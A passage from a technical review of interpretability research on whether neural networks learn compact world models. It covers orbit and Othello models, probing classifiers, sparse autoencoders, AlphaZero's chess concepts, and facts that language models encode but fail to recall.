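where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that receives only the last two positions has to supply the acceleration itself. In such a network, the researchers could read out the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). A network with 100 past positions represented the force less precisely (about 0.9) but had an almost perfect representation of the orbit's ellipse (0.998), including the lengths of its axes. It had arrived at Kepler's description, and it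 predicted better than the Newtonian network, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

This is good evidence that the original failure was partly due to design choices and that transformers can represent the force. It also shows that the network with the lower error may not be the one that learned the deeper law. The experiment is less encouraging as a model for discovery. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation is second-order, and they knew which quantity to look for. Also, all their simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended on position alone.

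*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the tokens and added physical structure in other ways. In one experiment, the network also had to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant over an orbit. This lowered the average error of its orbit forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units, and the error fell in all five training runs. Another version used positions relative to the star and learned how its internal state for a planet should change from one moment to the next. After training on a few force labels, the average cosine between predicted and true force directions improved partially, from 0.34 to 0.54, in a single training run, where 1 would mean the right direction every time. Angular momentum also drifted more in the most accurate forecaster than in a less accurate variant.

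Sometimes the training data fit more than one law, and then no change of architecture helps. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both pull with strength 1 at distance 1, and a planet moving there at speed 1 traces exactly the same circle under either law. Even an endless, noiseless recording of that circle would not reveal which force was acting. But a planet released from rest at distance 2 would start to fall with an acceleration of 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. The same ambiguity applies to scientific data sets that record a system only in its usual condition. It does not explain the failure of the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues, whose training data included elongated orbits with the sun off-center, which a spring-like force would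 not produce.

Large language models have read about Newton's law, so their difficulty is recognising where it applies. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planet positions from five solar systems and ten force values per system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor, and the predictions implied simple but incorrect laws. By contrast, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets a model run experiments in invented worlds. After 16 rounds in one such world, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program and an explanation in which attraction falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r². The model was newer and the task different, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experiments contributed. But the result shows that a current model can find a compact law and state it in words, and when it does, researchers don't need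 interpretability to recover the law.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Manhattan, where the true street map is known. They turned taxi trips into lists of directions such as "north, east, east" and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal. The model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination.

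Checking whether a model's next move is legal is a weak test. In one invented game, two players drop disks into the seven columns of a board 1,000 rows high, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. The taxi study therefore examined longer continuations. Two routes that lead to the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same onward routes. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1.

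The researchers also tried to reconstruct a street map from routes that a model generated. They used the true intersections and added a false street only when the model's directions left no alternative. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Random errors alone would not explain these flaws, because correct routes with errors inserted at the same rate yielded a map much closer to the real one. The flaws also affected performance. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the turns with random legal detours, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. When they replaced half of the turns, it fell to zero.

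Training on random walks through the city helped considerably. The resulting model scored 0.50 on the test of equivalent routes and still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time with detours at half of the turns. Random walks follow sequences of intersections that drivers would not normally choose, so memorized popular routes are of little use in predicting them.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, used the same random walks but trained for six passes instead of one. They also trained one model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This model gave identical continuations to 71 percent of equivalent routes, compared with 65 percent for an ordinary transformer trained for as long. With detours at three quarters of the turns, the share of valid routes rose from 85 to 95 percent. The reconstructed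 map had fewer false streets, but still had some. On ordinary English text, the added objective slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.5 to 10.8, so someone judging these language models by loss alone would have preferred the one without it.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models, like schoolchildren, learn one procedure for subtraction and apply it to any pair of numbers. They ran the open model Llama3-8B on problems such as 226 − 68, replaced the activation of one component at a time with its value from a different problem, and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. This identified a small part of the network that accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

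Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. Suppose another neuron boosts answers ending in 8. Together, the two neurons boost 158, 168 and 178 the most, and a few more such rules can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such patterns, and concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm or a memorized table.

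Later studies found more structure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of neurons handle separate digits of the answer, and argues that arithmetic in these models is not merely heuristic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence on both sides, including a proposed "Clock" algorithm that adds numbers by combining rotations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though its activations for the twelve months form a circle, which would suggest that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a different question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

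The same 28 neurons perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into groups that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. Someone examining these neurons one at a time might well describe each as a heuristic ("responds to sums ending in 4"), although together they form a reusable mechanism for adding. It is unclear how much of the bag of heuristics described earlier can be explained this way. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations and regard such cycles as only part of what they found. Either way, the months example shows that a clear geometric pattern in the activations can suggest the wrong algorithm.

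Even a bag of heuristics is something the model has learned, so it supports the inference from better performance to learned information. But it undermines the hope of finding a short principle. In arithmetic, a list of several thousand partial rules would be a poor substitute for the method people already have. In medicine, where experts rely on many partial rules, such a list could be valuable if each rule were true and checkable.

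### Identical outputs from different internals

Two networks can produce the same output even if only one of them has an orderly internal structure. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. A small network draws each picture by computing a color for every pair of coordinates. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by the usual method to draw one of these pictures, a skull, and its output was nearly indistinguishable from the original.

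Kumar and colleagues then changed single weights. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, comparable changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face. They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, separately in several places, and entangled because a single weight affects unrelated features. They hypothesise that ordinary training produces such representations in large models too.

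The experiment shows that performance alone cannot establish whether a network has the expected structure. It is much less certain that this finding extends to large models. A network trained on a single picture of a skull never has to draw the skull with its mouth open, so nothing in its training favors representing the mouth separately. A large model encounters the same regularities in many variations, which may lead it to represent each regularity once and reuse it.

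### Gene activity without gene regulation

Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers hoped the networks would learn gene regulation, meaning which genes switch others on or off. Both are transformers, so they use *attention*, a mechanism that determines how much each gene in the input contributes to the processing of every other gene. The attention pattern could be mistaken for a map of regulation.

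*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) discusses a systematic study in which these patterns reflected co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active in the same cells. Genes A and B may be active together because A regulates B, because B regulates A, or because a third gene regulates both. In all three cases, one gene's activity helps a model predict the other's, so the training task does little to make the model distinguish them.

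They differ when someone intervenes, because switching off A changes B only in the first case. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared several such models with deliberately simple baselines on predicting how a cell's gene activity changes after experimenters alter one or two genes. None of the models beat the baselines. For two genes, one baseline added up the effects of altering each gene separately, so it contained no information about how genes interact.

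These results concern particular models. Attention is also only one part of a transformer, so other activations may contain regulatory information that the attention patterns do not show. The failure on interventions is harder to explain this way, because a model that had learned which genes regulate which, and could use that information, should have gained some advantage there.

### When a compact principle is likely

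*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes the laws of Kepler and Newton as compression. As with Greene's news articles, the full description includes both the model and whatever it leaves unexplained. A general law is valuable because it explains more and more kinds of data while keeping the model short. Ordinary training, however, minimises only what is left unexplained, so the model's length doesn't matter until the network runs out of capacity.

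Large networks have enough capacity to memorise many sums. About 500,000 pairs of whole numbers have a sum of at most 1,000, and a table of all the sums, at 10 bits each, would take up 5 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter measured for memorised random data, a model with 8 billion parameters could store almost 29 billion bits. The table would use less than one five-thousandth of that, so the model's size doesn't force it to learn a rule for addition. The small network in which Neel Nanda and colleagues found a Fourier algorithm was trained on a single task, with a penalty on large weights that favoured an efficient solution.

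A lower loss on more data of the same kind is weak evidence that a model has learned a compact principle, because extra rules of thumb or a better fit to familiar cases can also lower the loss. A gain that persists under detours, new starting conditions or interventions is stronger evidence, because a collection of local rules is more likely to fail there. Compact structure is also more likely when the training data are too varied for the model to rely on familiar cases, as with the random walks, or when the design limits what else the model can use, as with the two past positions. For a gene model, an improvement in predicting the effects of switching genes off would be a better reason to search for regulatory mechanisms than a much larger improvement in predicting activity in undisturbed cells.

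## Probes for concepts that researchers can label

To find the gravitational force inside an orbit network, researchers computed the true force on each planet and checked whether a weighted sum of the network's activations could reproduce it. Such a readout is a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen property from another network's activations. Probing is one of the oldest ways to examine what a network has learned, and it takes four steps:

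1. Choose a property and label many inputs with it. For a chess network, someone might mark each of 10,000 positions with 1 if the player to move can capture the opposing queen and with 0 if not.
2. Run the network on every position and record the activations h of one layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from these activations alone, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on positions that it did not train on.

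The usual classifier is linear. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Suppose a layer has only two activations and training arrives at w = (3, −1) and b = −2. For a position with activations (2, 1), the sum is 3×2 − 1×1 − 2 = 3, so the probe puts the probability that the queen can be captured at 0.95. For a position with activations (0, 1), the sum is −3 and the probability 0.05.

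Researchers keep the classifier simple because a neuron in the network's next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe detects information that the network itself could pick up in one step. Researchers have used probes on many language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this work and the doubts about what a high score means.

### What the input already contains

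A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't hold any information that the input lacks. Information theory calls this the *data-processing inequality*:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S),

where S is the input, R the activations and T the property. The *mutual information* I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, contain as much information about a sentence's linguistic structure as the sentence itself. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could reconstruct the sentence exactly from the activations. A perfect probe would therefore do as well on the sentence as on BERT's activations, and researchers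 could learn something about language from its score but nothing about BERT.

In chess, the position determines whether the queen can be captured, so any network that preserves the position contains that information, even one with random weights that plays terribly. We therefore learn little from showing that a network "contains" a concept in this sense. To recover knowledge, researchers need to know how easily they can read the concept from the activations and whether the network uses it.

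### Control tasks

A powerful probe might learn the property by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using English text in which every word had one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They then created a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised which word has which tag.

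Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe could have reached much of its score by memorising words. It also often mistagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had learned its own rule by combining two cues, the final *s* and the capital letter.

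Selectivity can also suggest an effect of training that accuracy barely shows. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe probably relied more on something that ELMo had learned.

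A control has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would help it answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

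Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a probe that shows the representation encodes a property and one that has only learned the task. They call this a "false dichotomy" in terms of mutual information, because a probe can learn the task only if the representation contains the information. They argue that researchers should therefore use the best probe they can build, however complex, since a weaker one underestimates the information. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language.

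Pimentel and colleagues measured how much information BERT adds to fixed word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. The word vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, a gain of 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. In six of eleven languages, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so these results show how much the estimates depend on limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

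### Measuring how easy a property is to read

One such definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use, for example all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any of them achieves in predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest they achieve without seeing X. The *usable information* is the difference:

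I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader who can't break the code can learn the plans only from the plain text. Similarly, a chess network can turn a list of piece locations into activations from which a linear probe can detect that the queen is in danger. The network adds no information about the position, but it puts the existing information in a form the probe can use. This answers the objection from the data-processing inequality, provided that researchers state which predictors they allow.

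Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily a probe can read a property from activations. They count the bits for both the data and the model, as Greene did for news articles. Here the data are the labels, which a sender transmits to a receiver who already has the activations, and the model is the probe. The number of bits for the probe depends on its size or, in a second version, on how many examples it needs, so a property that is hard to read has a longer code.

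With a large nonlinear probe on ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3 percent) than for real ones (93.7 percent). But the code length was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones, so the real tags were much easier to read. When Voita and Titov let training prune the probe, its second layer kept 33 neurons for the real tags and 214 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and code length never did.

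### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so any human concept in its network must have come from the game itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network at many points during a million-step training run to find out which concepts appeared and when. They used programs to produce the labels. The scoring rules of the chess engine Stockfish 8 covered broad concepts such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety and mobility, and the researchers wrote programs for 116 narrower concepts, including forks and pins.

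Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to find chance patterns. The researchers therefore chose w and b to minimise

average of (w·h + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

where c is the value of the concept. (For yes-or-no concepts, they put w·h + b through σ.) The second term penalises every weight, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. As controls, they probed the raw input for the same concepts and the activations for random numbers.

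Early in AlphaZero's training, probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. Their accuracy started to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps the R² in the middle of the network exceeded 0.75. Accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. The order was similar for the concepts that influenced AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. Material started to influence it at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later.

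The network's play improved rapidly over the same period, and it discovered the standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the main advance from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety. In games between the latter two versions that began with sharp, tactical openings, the 64,000-step version won 82 percent and lost 4 percent.

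As AlphaZero got stronger, concepts that people consider important became easier for probes to detect in its network, and a strong player noticed corresponding changes in its games. This is unusually direct evidence that better performance reflects something learned. But so much changed within a few thousand training steps that the timing can't show which concept caused which improvement. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure only correlation. A probe for king safety may be detecting something else that usually accompanies a safe king.

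Probes never did well on some concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same color of square as a bishop. Other concepts, such as threats, were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones. The network may compute threats as an intermediate step and then discard them, or convert them into a form that a linear probe can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe doesn't prove the structure is absent, since nonlinear probes have sometimes recovered more.

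*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed an AlphaZero network trained on the board game Hex for concepts, and used test positions to check whether it could use each concept to win. By the end of training, it could do so for all the helpful concepts. But in a quarter of the tests with moves that can't affect the outcome, it still played such a move. Those moves did little harm to its results, so training put little pressure on it to distinguish them from other moves, even though people find that distinction useful.

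### Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads

One way to test for use is to erase the information. In a method by Elazar and colleagues, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises, researchers remove the directions that a probe relies on and measure how much the model's performance changes. For a single direction w, the new activations are

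h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

In the example with two activations, (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1.5) and (0, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.9). The weighted sum w·h′ is now zero for both positions, so the probe gives the same output for both. If the network still predicts as well as before, it wasn't relying on that direction, though it may hold the same information elsewhere.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a concept by changing the activations to represent a different fact and checking whether the output changes to match. Concepts that are easy to read from the activations can fail this test. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models represent the category that a word belongs to. Linear methods could recover the category in all four, but in Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the same directions often had little effect on the words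 the model predicted. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, full probes performed about equally well at every layer, so their accuracy did not indicate that interventions would have by far their clearest effect at one early layer.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a probe passing this test involves Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. The model was given only lists of moves such as "E3, D3", with no board and no rules, and was trained to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the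 time. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate on test games was still only 0.02 percent.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network, so the probes' own power couldn't explain their accuracy.

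Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one disc had changed color, and let the network continue. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the old board. If the network used the board represented in its activations, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have encountered in training.

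Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes had performed poorly because the discs were labelled by colour. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe with fixed weights cannot identify black discs from this representation. With the labels *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, the accuracy of linear probes in the best layer rose from 75 to 99.6 percent.

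Nanda and colleagues also simplified the intervention. They turned an opponent's disc into one's own by adding a multiple of the probe's *mine* direction to the activations at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the more elaborate method.

Even so, the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be decoded. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Interventions on the board representation also work late in the game, so it still affects the network's predictions there.

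The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses the board for the task it trained on. This is compatible with an Othello transformer's poor score on the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network learns a new task.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, many researchers have turned from probes to *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

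h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where most of the a's are zero for any given input. Researchers treat each item, or *feature*, as a candidate for a concept that the model uses. If the features really are the model's concepts, a classifier that reads a few of them should match or beat a probe that reads the raw activations.

So far, classifiers based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually haven't beaten ordinary ones at detecting labelled concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared choosing from a collection of ordinary classifiers with choosing from the same collection plus SAE-based ones. With about a thousand balanced training examples per data set, the larger collection did slightly worse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeated the comparison on artificial activations whose true features were known in advance. On the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms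 and is 1 for a perfect detector, linear probes averaged 0.974 and the best SAE reached about 0.88. Noisy labels are therefore unlikely to explain the gap in language models.

Whether SAEs outperform simpler methods depends on the details of the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which SAEs seemed better than ordinary probes at combining information from many tokens, until the researchers allowed the probes to weigh the tokens as well. For steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations, *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responded that SAEs can outperform those baselines. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both SAEs and probes fail when known features occur in new combinations, which a standard test on held-out examples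 wouldn't reveal.

SAEs can also help show what a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into SAE features. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction rarely changed the model's behavior. Removing features chosen by a method that took their activations into account changed it in 17.6 percent of cases, almost three times as often. A probe can therefore be accurate largely because of features that the model barely relies on.

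### No label, no probe

Comparing probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a concept that someone has already labelled favors probes, because the probe learns from those labels while the SAE builds its dictionary without them. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted well how far the model would misjudge a particle's direction, and no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for predicting this error. But the SAE had separated clean signals from auxiliary detector activity without being trained to make that distinction.

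Like other concept-based methods, a probe can only test for a concept that researchers have already specified. McGrath and colleagues could confirm that AlphaZero represents mobility, but they could not probe for an idea that no chess player has had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore searched AlphaZero's activations without labels to find new concepts for grandmasters. A probe can also miss a familiar concept if its label is slightly off. Linear probes failed to find the board in Othello-GPT until researchers labelled it from the point of view of the player to move.

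A probe's errors sometimes reveal information that its labels don't capture. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's network, then looked at the positions where it was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can leave out such a capture because its search will play out the exchange, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of the exchange itself. The errors reflected a real difference between the two programs, but it took people who knew chess to identify it.

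## Facts a model can recognise but does not state

Volvo Buses makes a bus called the B58, and BMW makes an engine with the same code. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Google's open language model Gemma 2 usually outputs "BMW", and it did not produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts. Yet a linear probe trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones ranked "Volvo Buses" first among the candidates. The example comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a definition of this kind of unstated knowledge and measures how common it is.

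### A definition based on ranking

One answer is a poor measure of what a model knows. It can change with the wording of the question, and a model that accepts "NYC" might still reject "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues therefore look at how well a scoring function S ranks many candidate answers to a question q. If A is the set of correct answers and B the set of plausible wrong ones, the model's knowledge of the fact according to S is

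K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| × |B|),

where each pair combines a correct answer a with a wrong answer b. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. If every correct answer outranks every wrong one, K is 1, while random scores would give about 0.5.

*External* scoring functions may use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens, while *internal* ones may use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to be chance.

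For the B58 question, three of the scoring functions gave these results:

| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | Self-check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
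| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. Answer probability ranks three of them correctly, because "Volvo" is more probable than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is the least probable of all six. For the self-check, the researchers show the model one candidate at a time, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability of a yes. The self-check ranks five pairs correctly, with a tie counted as a failure, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

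A probe can achieve a perfect K without giving any candidate a high probability. This one gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so it would have rejected all six candidates if it had classified each one separately.

### The gap in three open models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, chosen because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and a separate language model marked them against an answer key. For 64 percent of questions, none of the samples matched the key, so the researchers added the key's answer to the candidate answers.

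The probe beat the external functions (answer probability, length-adjusted answer probability, and the self-check) for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best external function, which was always the self-check. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, largely because Llama's self-check worked well. Comparing the probe with answer probability alone would have made Llama's hidden knowledge look much larger.

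For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 percent under a stricter count, which included only questions where none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording and the answer's probability was below 1 percent.

The practical gain was small. With ordinary decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, the models answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent, a relative improvement of 12 percent. But choosing the sample with the highest answer probability gave 22.3 percent, so using the activations added 1.4 percentage points. When the researchers added the correct answers that were missing from the samples, the probe chose correctly 32.0 percent of the time, a further gain of about 40 percent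 relative to ordinary decoding. This further gain can't be achieved in practice because adding the missing answers requires the answer key.

### Recognition and recall

Earlier work had found larger gaps with looser comparisons. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reported a 40 percent difference between how accurately a probe classified statements and how accurately the model answered on TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit falsehoods. The researchers then tried to close the gap by shifting the model's activations along directions associated with truth as it answered. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. This sometimes raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 30 to 40 points where the model usually gave a wrong answer or had no clear favorite, but it hardly helped where the model was already mostly right.

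Comparing a probe that judges answers with a model that must produce them partly measures how much easier recognition is than recall. Most people could pick the capital of Kazakhstan from a list of four cities more reliably than they could name it. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison, because all the scoring functions receive the same candidates and the self-check is also a test of recognition. The 9 percent figure, however, covers answers that the model could recognise with a probe's help but not recall.

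When the model also sees the candidate answers, the gap between its accuracy and a probe's nearly disappears for ordinary facts. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option and compared their accuracy with that of two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On four of five knowledge tests, the probes scored within 0.6 points of the models. On the fifth, in the humanities, the probes did about 3 points better. Their lead was about 20 points on TruthfulQA and reached 29 on questions about age stereotypes.

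Some of those larger leads may come from what the probes learned about the tests. In the stereotype questions, "undetermined" is the right answer about half the time. Llama chose it in 13 to 27 percent of cases, and the probes chose it in 38 to 51 percent. A probe can learn from its training labels that this option is often right, which can raise its score but isn't knowledge that the model had and did not state.

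Recall can also fail in much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only their answers. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. It counted as *known* if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, since superseded, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they did not reason in writing first.

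The definitions exaggerate this gap, because a fact counts as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after four. A model that passed each question independently 93 percent of the time would pass all four only 75 percent of the time. But other evidence points to a recall problem. Most of the models did worse on the reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did noticeably worse on them in multiple-choice form, so they had evidently learned the connection in both directions.

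Models can recover many such facts by reasoning first. In models built for reasoning, this recovered 40 to 65 percent of facts that were encoded but not directly known, and far fewer of those that were not encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps even with simple questions that don't require working anything out. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent, so the extra computation helps by itself. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. But when the model invented facts in its reasoning, a wrong answer became more likely.

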